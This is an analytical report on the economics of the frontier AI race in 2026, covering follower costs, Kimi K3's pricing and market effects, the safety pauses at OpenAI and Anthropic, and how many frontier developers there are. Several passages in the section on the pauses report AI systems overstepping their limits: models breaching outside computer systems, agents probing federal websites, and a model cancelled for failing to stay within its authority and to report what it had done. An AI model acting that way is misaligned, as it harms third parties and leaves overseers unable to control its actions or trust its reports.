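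Some methods also work better at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two such methods, including the switch to the transformer. In its experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a very small scale, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the compute. The study extrapolates a long way from these experiments to the size of real models, but if it is right, a follower with less compute gains less from the same discovery than a leader does.

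A follower with a tenth of the leaders' training compute would need about 17 months to match what they use now, even if its compute grew fivefold a year, as theirs has. Followers could probably keep advancing the frontier, but more slowly and at a cost much closer to what the leaders pay now.

Chip limits make fivefold growth hard for Chinese developers. Export controls did not stop DeepSeek from training V3, which needed only 2,048 chips. But by the estimate above, training V4-Pro would have occupied that whole cluster for more than five months, leaving no chips for experiments or users. DIGITIMES reported in *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) that DeepSeek would double its peak-hour prices to manage computing resources. Epoch AI thinks the compute gap with American labs is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, although Chinese labs can rent chips abroad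 and domestic production may eventually catch up.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek may now restrict the release of weights in some circumstances. Such restrictions would hurt smaller labs that had planned to build on its best model, because they might then have to train their own.

Following the leaders gets more expensive every year, even without chip limits. If their costs grow 3.5-fold a year, a developer that always spends 32% as much will see its own costs grow at the same rate. DeepSeek relied mainly on High-Flyer's money until June 2026, when it took its first outside investment, 50 billion yuan. By October it had raised another $15 billion, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). The $15 billion is more than 2,500 times the reported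 cost of training V3 and R1.

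## What Kimi K3 did to prices and rivals

DeepSeek charged about 96% less for R1 than OpenAI charged for o1-preview. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up backed by Alibaba and Tencent, instead priced Kimi K3 not far below the leaders' models in July 2026. K3 was close to the frontier, and Moonshot then gave away its weights.

### A near-frontier model that was not cheap

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 50 billion of them for each token, according to an estimate in *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Moonshot AI says in *Kimi K3* (2026) that its new design gets about 2.5 times as much out of the same compute as K2, its predecessor, did. Moonshot used that saving to build a bigger model, as TMTPost points out in *Kimi K3发布后，最慌的不是英伟达*.

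At launch, K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Claude Opus 4.8. In blind tests, developers preferred it to every leading American model for building web interfaces, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Fable 5 and Sol overall.

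K3 was much further behind in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American government testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tests of exploiting flaws in a web browser's code, K3 never managed to run code of its choosing, while the best models did so in about 20.

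The table uses figures from Taboga to compare prices at K3's launch. The last column gives the cost of running the whole Intelligence Index.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the full index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
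| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

K3's output tokens cost half as much as Sol's, but running the full set of tests on K3 cost only 29% less, because it generated about twice as many tokens as the typical model. It was also the slowest of the six. Per output token, K3 cost nearly four times as much as Moonshot's previous model, K2.6, and 17 times as much as DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

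Customers still signed up, and three days after the launch Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). It released the weights on July 27 (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*), so other companies could then serve the customers that Moonshot didn't have enough chips to serve.

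### Prices after K3

Over the next three months, prices rose for the cheapest models and fell for some of the leaders' models. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that on August 16 DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first increase in list prices for an open model.

In October Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3. GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same, and Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Since July, OpenAI had cut the output price of its Sol models by two-thirds, and Anthropic had cut that of its Opus models by a fifth. Part of OpenAI's cut reflects a change in its range, since Sol was its flagship in July but ranked below the more expensive GPT-6 Astra by October.

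K3 probably added to the pressure on the leaders, but OpenAI and Anthropic were also competing hard with each other, and nobody has separated the two effects. DeepSeek's price increase shows that a chip shortage can raise prices even when good models are plentiful.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed one, according to the newest independent estimate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched the open model's score on a general index. On December 3, K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, compared with 130 days for R1. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

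Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI (2026) found an average of four months since January, and Mozilla got 4.4 months based on the length of tasks models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for hacking. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) reports that the US government's testers put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. Customers with demanding work may therefore see a larger gap than a general index suggests. Raschka also compares only public models, and the leading labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

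It isn't clear that the gap is shrinking. SemiAnalysis found that open models caught up twice as fast in each new era of AI, most recently in about five to six months, but that trend rests on only three eras. Epoch AI's average for the gap was three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

### The leader's recovery problem

If a follower matches a leader's model before the leader has recovered its investment, the leader's profit depends on how quickly its customers leave. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $0.5 billion a month above its running costs, so the developer needs six months to recover its money. If a close substitute takes all its sales after four months, the developer has earned $2 billion and loses $1 billion.

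Customers seldom leave all at once, though. A company that has built its software around one model may have to rewrite its instructions, reconnect its tools, reset permissions and test everything again. If the developer loses a share d of its remaining sales each month after the substitute arrives,

further earnings = $0.5 billion × (1 − d) ÷ d.

| Sales lost each month after month four | Further earnings | Final profit or loss |
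|---|---|---|
| All | $0 | −$1 billion |
| Half | $0.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| A third | $1 billion | $0 |
| A fifth | $2 billion | +$1 billion |

The formula assumes that the model stays on sale indefinitely, but if the developer loses a fifth of its customers each month, more than 90% of the further earnings arrive within a year. The developer can therefore lose customers quite quickly and still break even.

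Products built on the model slow the loss further. Although K3 scored higher on SemiAnalysis' tests, the firm's staff still preferred Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it. If half of the developer's sales come through a product whose users stay, the developer keeps earning $0.25 billion a month and breaks even in month eight.

The developer could also keep its customers by cutting its price, but its earnings would fall by a larger percentage than the price because the model would cost just as much to run. Suppose it takes in $1 billion a month and spends half of that on running the model. A 30% price cut reduces its monthly earnings from $0.5 billion to $0.2 billion, so it needs five months instead of two to recover the last $1 billion.

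The leaders have defended themselves mainly by releasing better models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within days of K3 and took first place on the Intelligence Index. If an update costs $0.3 billion and keeps sales at their full level, the developer in the example recovers its $3.3 billion in under seven months.

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a model every 51 days on average, according to SemiAnalysis. A model earning $0.5 billion a month would bring in only about $0.84 billion in that time, so a developer that spent $3 billion afresh on each release would go bankrupt. It has to spread most of the cost over several versions that share the same initial training and research. Followers can do this too. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro only three months after K3, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) explains that it is K3 with further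 training.

### Whether American customers are switching

Some American companies have already moved to Chinese models. Taboga cites the start-up Lindy, which reportedly saved several million dollars by moving all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. He also uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends customers' requests to models from many developers. The table shows how much of OpenRouter's traffic went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

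| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Closed models from the four labs, trillion tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four labs' share fell sharply in six months, even though the number of tokens they handled almost tripled. K3 can't explain much of the change, because the last week in the table began four days after K3 launched and before Moonshot released the weights. Mozilla found that seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight.

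OpenRouter is a poor sample of American business, however. Its customers come from many countries, and it attracts developers who like to switch between models, while large companies often buy directly from a lab or a cloud provider. It is also small. Fireworks, which hosts open models, handles over 40 trillion tokens a day, more in two days than OpenRouter handled in that July week. Token counts also overstate spending on open models, because their tokens usually cost much less than those from closed models.

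The Republican chairs of two US House committees described the same shift in a report on November 20, 2026. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, they named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor among the users of Chinese models, and said companies chose them because they were cheap, easy to customise and good. The chairs see this as a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work. Their examples show that well-known companies use Chinese models, but not how much of their work these companies have moved to them.

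Sales figures show little sign that customers are leaving Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies' revenue grew by nearly half in the quarter when K3 came out, and price cuts and discounts left Anthropic's revenue only 3–4% lower than it would otherwise have been. So far, customers seem to be using cheap models mostly for additional work, and competition has reduced the leaders' margins more than their sales.

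Many companies also struggle to put open models into production. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Developers who gave up on open models mostly blamed the work of running them. If hosting companies take over that work, the leaders will lose some of their protection from open competitors, even if the gap in model quality doesn't narrow.

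### Which shares fell

Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared how financial markets reacted to R1 and K3. He measured the change in closing prices from January 24 to 27, 2025, when R1 alarmed investors, and from July 15 to 17, 2026, around K3's launch.

| | R1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
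| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | Not listed | −35.1% |

The wider market fell by almost the same amount after R1 and K3, but different companies suffered most. Taboga argues that R1 made investors doubt how many chips AI would need, which hurt Nvidia. K3 didn't reduce the need for chips, so investors mainly learned that there was one more good supplier. That was worst for Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, and MiniMax, which sold similar models and little else. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the best open-weight model until K3 appeared. Alibaba also makes open models, but it has cloud and online shopping businesses too.

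Contracts that tracked the expected share prices of Anthropic and OpenAI fell by only 1.8% and 5.0%. The contracts traded on cryptocurrency exchanges with few participants, so they are weak evidence on their own, but they are consistent with the other evidence. Followers may take customers and investors from one another before they take many from the leaders.

Taboga doesn't claim to have isolated the effect of either model. He didn't adjust for other news, which included company earnings, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. He also chose the dates after seeing when prices moved.

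A further doubt is that part of the fall in Taboga's window seems to have come before the news of K3. Chinese reports date the launch to July 17. TMTPost's daily figures show that Zhipu fell 28.5% that day, which means it had already lost about 9% the day before. TMTPost also mentions a sell-off in Hong Kong technology shares, large earlier gains, and the end of a period in which early shareholders could not sell.

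Even so, Zhipu's shares fell another 19.6% on July 20, bringing their loss over three trading days to almost half their value. That makes Zhipu's next model more expensive to fund, because the company would now have to give new investors a stake of about 16% to raise what a 9% stake would have raised before the fall.

Zhipu did not leave the race. By October its next model, GLM-5.3, led all open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

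### What 01.AI and Baichuan gave up

Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares only in January 2026, so market data can't show whether R1 also hurt Chinese followers. But 01.AI and Baichuan, two private start-ups that had trained their own general-purpose models, stopped competing to build the best ones in 2025, which suggests that DeepSeek's rise did hurt Chinese followers.

01.AI gave up training very large models and moved much of its training team into a joint laboratory with Alibaba. 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, argued that only the largest companies could afford to keep training such models. His company turned to selling business software that runs on other developers' models, including DeepSeek's. Baichuan narrowed its work to medicine and has since built medical models on Alibaba's Qwen.

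Both companies left the race in the sense that they no longer train general-purpose models near the frontier. A better model that anyone could download had reduced what they could earn from their own models, while the cost of training the next one kept rising. 01.AI could also build its new business on DeepSeek's models without paying to train them.

DeepSeek probably sped up these decisions more than it caused them. 01.AI announced its change of direction in early January 2025, after DeepSeek released V3 but before it released R1, and Baichuan had been working on medical AI before either model came out. Both also faced much larger Chinese companies that could sell models at a loss.

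### Paying for the next model

A developer that gives away its weights can still sell access to the model. Moonshot charges for K3 through its own service, sells subscriptions for up to $199 a month and offers a version for businesses. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that releasing the weights also lets a company with few chips use other companies' computing power. Those companies spread Moonshot's model, but a customer who runs K3 on an American cloud pays the cloud company, and Moonshot may get nothing.

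K3's size protects some of Moonshot's sales. The company recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. At the rent Anthropic paid SpaceX under their June contract, 64 chips would cost about $2.9 million a year, so a customer that spends less than that on K3 has little financial reason to host it alone. A cloud company could still share the chips among many customers and undercut Moonshot.

Moonshot also waits before it releases a model's weights, which kept K3 exclusive to the company for 11 days and K3.1 Pro for 12. In June, its revenue was about $300 million a year, or only about $10 million every 12 days, according to reports that TMTPost collected.

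Investors therefore pay for most of Moonshot's development. The company raised about $2 billion in May, nearly seven times its annual revenue at the June rate. It soon began seeking up to $2 billion more at a valuation of about $30 billion, or 100 times that revenue. A strong free model helps it raise money by showing investors and developers what its team can do.

Moonshot has kept its costs down by reusing K3 for K3.1 Pro, but it will eventually need a new base model. K3 uses about as many parameters per token as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. If Moonshot trained it on a similar amount of data, the final run cost around $16 million, and all the research compute behind it cost perhaps $70–170 million. Moonshot's revenue could cover that if the company had no other costs, but it also has to pay its staff and run its models for customers. A larger successor would also need more chips.

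Moonshot could earn a larger share of what customers spend on its models by keeping its next model's weights private, as Meta now does with its best models. But it would then lose the help of outside hosts, and it would still lack the chips to serve everyone who wants to use its models.

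## Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused without leaving

The companies that left the race or cut back did so mainly because of money, customers or chips. Safety concerns and government orders could also make a company stop. In 2026 they led OpenAI and Anthropic to halt some of their work, but both companies are still in the race.

### What each company stopped

| 2026 | Company | What stopped | How long | What continued |
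|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic | Access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | About two and a half weeks | Its other models |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models due for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, but no end date for the largest run | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | No end date | Safety work and sales of existing models |
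| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | Work on later models |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Other research |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, and reinforcement learning is the later trial-and-error stage.

Only the June withdrawal followed a government order. The government put export controls on the two Claude models, citing national security, and Anthropic disabled the models for all its customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). By July 1, the Commerce Department had allowed Anthropic to switch them back on (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). The ban did little visible damage. Anthropic's adjusted profit was 19% of its revenue in the second quarter, which ended while the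 ban was in force.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in the summer that their AI systems had breached outside computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, attributes the slowdown to the company's own breach and to early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI used the two-week pause to tighten and test its research environments. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

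In late September OpenAI paused training again, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. It said it would resume only when confident of additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Days later it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*).

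Anthropic wanted to use its November delay to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. It said no incident had prompted the delay. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

### Why they paused

OpenAI's choices fit its stated concern about the models fairly well. It suspended the training that lets its most capable models use tools, which is closely related to what had gone wrong, and let smaller runs continue. The best evidence is that it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model that it had already paid to train and that was better than its predecessor in some ways. A company that only wanted to save money would have had little reason to do that.

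Many people building these models were also worried before OpenAI paused. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI replied that the world would need to pace AI development "at some point in the future". OpenAI slowed its own work within weeks.

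Political pressure probably affected the timing. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening Senate action when OpenAI announced its August slowdown. The September pause followed disclosures about government websites. But President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and there is no sign that officials ordered either pause. A company may still slow down to make an order less likely.

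A compute shortage is a more plausible explanation for Anthropic's delay than for OpenAI's cancelled release. At the rent in Anthropic's June contract with SpaceX, six weeks on 100,000 GPUs would cost about $530 million. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, so it could have used those chips elsewhere. It also expected SpaceX to deliver the last of its capacity in December, just before the new start date. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. An outside evaluator would need access to Anthropic's records to rule this out.

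Siegler mentions the cynical view that the leading labs want to "pull up the drawbridge" behind them. That view explains their support for regulation better than it explains the pauses, which give smaller rivals time to catch up. Safety rules can favour large companies because much of the cost of complying is fixed. If testing and audits cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.07% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 17% of the revenue of a developer making $300 million a year, which was Moonshot's annual rate in June. Lawmakers could avoid much of this disadvantage by exempting smaller developers.

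Concern about the models therefore seems to be the main reason for OpenAI's pauses. For Anthropic, the public evidence can't separate concern from convenience.

Safety concerns or government action could still take a company out of the race. Dario Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. A government could force a company out by banning its training runs, or by keeping its best models off the market until it ran short of money. On its second-quarter figures, Anthropic's adjusted profit would disappear if it lost between 19% and 28% of its revenue, depending on how far it could cut costs other than compute, so a long ban could do far more harm than the one in June.

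### The cost of pausing alone

A company that pauses alone gives up part of its lead. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The leader in the earlier example earns $1.5 billion a month until a rival matches its model and $0.3 billion a month afterwards, so losing six weeks of its lead costs it about $1.7 billion. If the rival pauses for the same six weeks, the leader keeps its lead, and that money is mostly delayed rather than lost.

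Investors don't seem to have expected Anthropic's delay to cost much. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, although other news may have helped.

A company might also refuse to stop alone for reasons that have nothing to do with profit. In a reply to StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley imagines a developer that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it leads and only 60% if someone else does. Stopping would then make a good outcome less likely, unless it persuaded others to slow down too. If a joint slowdown raised the chance to 95%, stopping alone would be worthwhile when

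95p + 60(1 − p) ≥ 80,

where p is the chance that the others follow. That requires p to be at least 57%. The trouble with this reasoning is that every developer can believe it is the safest one. They would then all keep going, and most of them would be wrong.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

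A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins safely, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's skill, and the best team leads the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up holds back as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, so the safest level the leader can afford is

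s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

A bigger lead therefore allows more safety. Adding teams usually reduces the lead, because the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1). The table shows the chance of disaster calculated from these formulas.

| Teams | μ/e = 1 | μ/e = 4 | μ/e = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 23% | 5% |
| 4 | 80% | 39% | 10% |
| 8 | 89% | 59% | 18% |

Going from two teams to eight raises the risk most in the middle column. The effect is weaker in the right column, where skill matters much more than cutting corners or the teams care little who wins, because the leader can usually take nearly full safety precautions. It is also weaker in the left column, where the race is already very dangerous with two teams. If each team knows only its own skill and enmity is low, an extra team can even reduce the risk, because the best team in a larger group tends to be more skilled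 and so has less need to cut corners.

In the paper's model, the danger also grows when teams know more about each other's skill. With four teams and μ/e = 1, the risk is 75% if nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own, and 80% if everyone knows everyone's. Public rankings of AI models supply this kind of information. Checks on a rival's safety measures, by contrast, can reassure a team that it doesn't need to cut corners to keep up.

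The model has one race and one winner, whereas AI developers compete over many generations of AI systems, and several can make money at once. A developer can also lose customers or face a ban after an accident, even if the harm is far from disastrous. Companies therefore have some reasons for caution that aren't in the model, but a shrinking lead should still make it harder to slow down for safety.

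### How much time the pauses buy

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimates that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland says this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying one training run while continuing its research, and the later run can use the results.

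This estimate also makes the delay look less harmful to Anthropic. If the company reaches the next important capabilities only a few days later, it loses little of its long-term lead, even if its next product is six weeks late.

Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Amodei sees this as a first step towards preventing AI from building better versions of itself without human guidance, and he suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

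| Waiting period | Source | Full automation of AI research | Later milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Lifland | About 2 weeks later | Nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 days | Lifland | About 2 months later | Nearly all white-collar work: 3.5–5 months later |
| 14 days | Gould and Bostock | — | Superintelligence: 37 days later |
| 60 days | Gould and Bostock | — | Superintelligence: 126 days later |

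Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Their estimates use the AI Futures Project's own model, so the two sets of estimates are not independent. Both sets of estimated delays fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026).

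### Whether fewer companies could slow down together

A joint slowdown would remove much of the cost of pausing alone, but each company would be tempted to break it. Suppose n equal companies share the market while they all go slowly. A company that secretly speeds up takes the whole market until the others find out, after which the race resumes and wipes out everyone's profit. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if

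n ≤ 1/(1 − δ),

where δ is what a company thinks a dollar is worth today if it arrives one detection period later. If a company values a dollar next year at 80 cents and cheating takes a year to discover, the agreement can hold among five companies at most. If the others can discover it within three months, δ rises to about 0.946 and the agreement can hold among 18.

Fewer competitors would therefore help, but faster detection could help more. This is a good argument for Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside every frontier company with roughly an employee's access. METR, an independent evaluator, has already examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

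Although there are only a few leading companies, they have not reached an agreement so far. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. However, the pauses of 2026 were separate decisions. Amodei says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Competition law is one obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back new products can also use the agreement to protect their profits.

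An agreement among American companies would also leave out Chinese developers, who by Amodei's estimate are rarely more than 6–12 months behind. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so China would have to take part. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research. They make verification central because the parties don't trust one another. If both governments can enforce limits on all their developers, the number of companies matters less.

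Relying on a few companies to slow down would also give them a great deal of power. They could decide which capabilities the public gets and when, and customers who disagreed would have few alternatives. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and especially to letting Amodei set the pace while his company is winning. In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Spreading power would make an agreement harder to negotiate, but no single company could decide when the slowdown should end.

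## How many frontier developers there are

Companies find it easier to slow down together when there are few of them. In late 2026, there are two to eight frontier developers, depending on whether one counts by revenue, capability, compute or price. Each method needs a cutoff, and some of the counts depend heavily on the cutoff chosen.

### Developers close to the best model

Three developers lead the field in capability. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third on the Intelligence Index on November 18. The table shows the highest known score for each of seven developers. The scores for Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai date from late October.

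| Developer | Model | Score | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 3 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | 4 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 19 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 44 | 21 |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | 32 | 33 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 32 | 33 |

A cutoff of 10 points gives three developers, as does any cutoff from 4 to 14. No other developer scored above 50 in late October, including Meta with its stronger Muse Wonder Full and SpaceX with Grok.

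In 2023 OpenAI had no close rival. By mid-2024, five groups had reached the level of GPT-4 and had the money to continue, according to *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. But GPT-4's level is a fixed standard that more companies pass every year, so the number above it can rise while the number close to the current best model falls.

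A capability ranking from a single month can mislead, as Google's results in 2026 show. In September its best model was at least 12 points behind the leader, so a ten-point cutoff would have excluded Google from the count. Then Gemini 4 Argon scored 12 points more than Google's previous best model, and 23 points more than its last model above the cheaper Flash range, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Four weeks later Gemini 4 Carbon took first place. Google had never stopped training models. It also offered Argon and Carbon to selected users first, so a ranking of publicly available models would have taken longer to include them.

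The choice of tests matters even more. In mid-October, five developers were within five points of the lead: Anthropic (58), Meta (56), Moonshot (55), OpenAI (53) and Google (53). After Artificial Analysis switched to harder tests on October 27, only OpenAI was still within five points of Anthropic, so the count fell from five to two even though the models were the same. Carbon's release the next day raised the count to three.

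Other rankings differ mostly in the order at the top. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.1 five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's index puts Astra ahead, 166 to 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). That index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a two-point lead equals roughly seven weeks of progress. In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology.

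More developers can count as frontier developers on an individual test than on an overall index. Carbon led the overall index in October, but Grok 4.7, Muse Wonder and Kimi K3.1 Pro all beat it on a test of office work, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). A customer who mainly needs office work has more suppliers to choose from than the overall ranking suggests.

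Measuring the gap in months also gives a higher count of frontier developers. Moonshot's best model is about three months behind the best public closed model, and Amazon's Ergo is just under six months behind. A six-month cutoff therefore includes at least five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and Amazon. A large gap in points can correspond to a short gap in time because the leaders are improving so fast. For example, Anthropic's best score rose from 58 to 65 in about three weeks.

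### Developers with enough compute

*Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* counted five companies that had enough compute to train at the frontier and were trying to build artificial general intelligence: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The post set a higher threshold for each year:

| Year | Smallest frontier training system | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips | $5–7 billion |
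| 2025 | 100,000 newer GB200 chips | $7–11 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000 chips of the newer kind, using about one gigawatt | $35–45 billion |

The same five companies seem to pass the 2026 threshold. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, according to an internal OpenAI memo. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, reached 1.4 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2026. Meta's Prometheus site has about one gigawatt, and Google owns more AI compute than any other company.

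However, most of these figures are company totals, while the threshold applies to a single training system. A gigawatt spread over a dozen sites may not be enough to train one very large model, although fast links can let the sites work together. SpaceX also rents much of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so the compute it keeps for Grok may be below the threshold.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much compute the same five developers were using at the end of 2025. It converts different chips into the number of H100s with the same computing power.

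| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 4 million |
| Meta's AI lab | Roughly half of Meta's total, which was at most 2.3 million |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20–30% of the world's working AI compute, and the labs at Google and Meta had about 15%, so the five used roughly 35–45%. Cloud companies also use their own chips to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for customers, which could raise that share by as much as five percentage points. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative, and the figures for Google and Meta are especially uncertain because both companies also use AI chips for work such as choosing advertisements.

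More than half of the world's AI compute was therefore outside the five leading developers, so a shortage of chips did not by itself limit the field to five. But companies were already using much of that compute for other work, and a newcomer would have had to outbid them.

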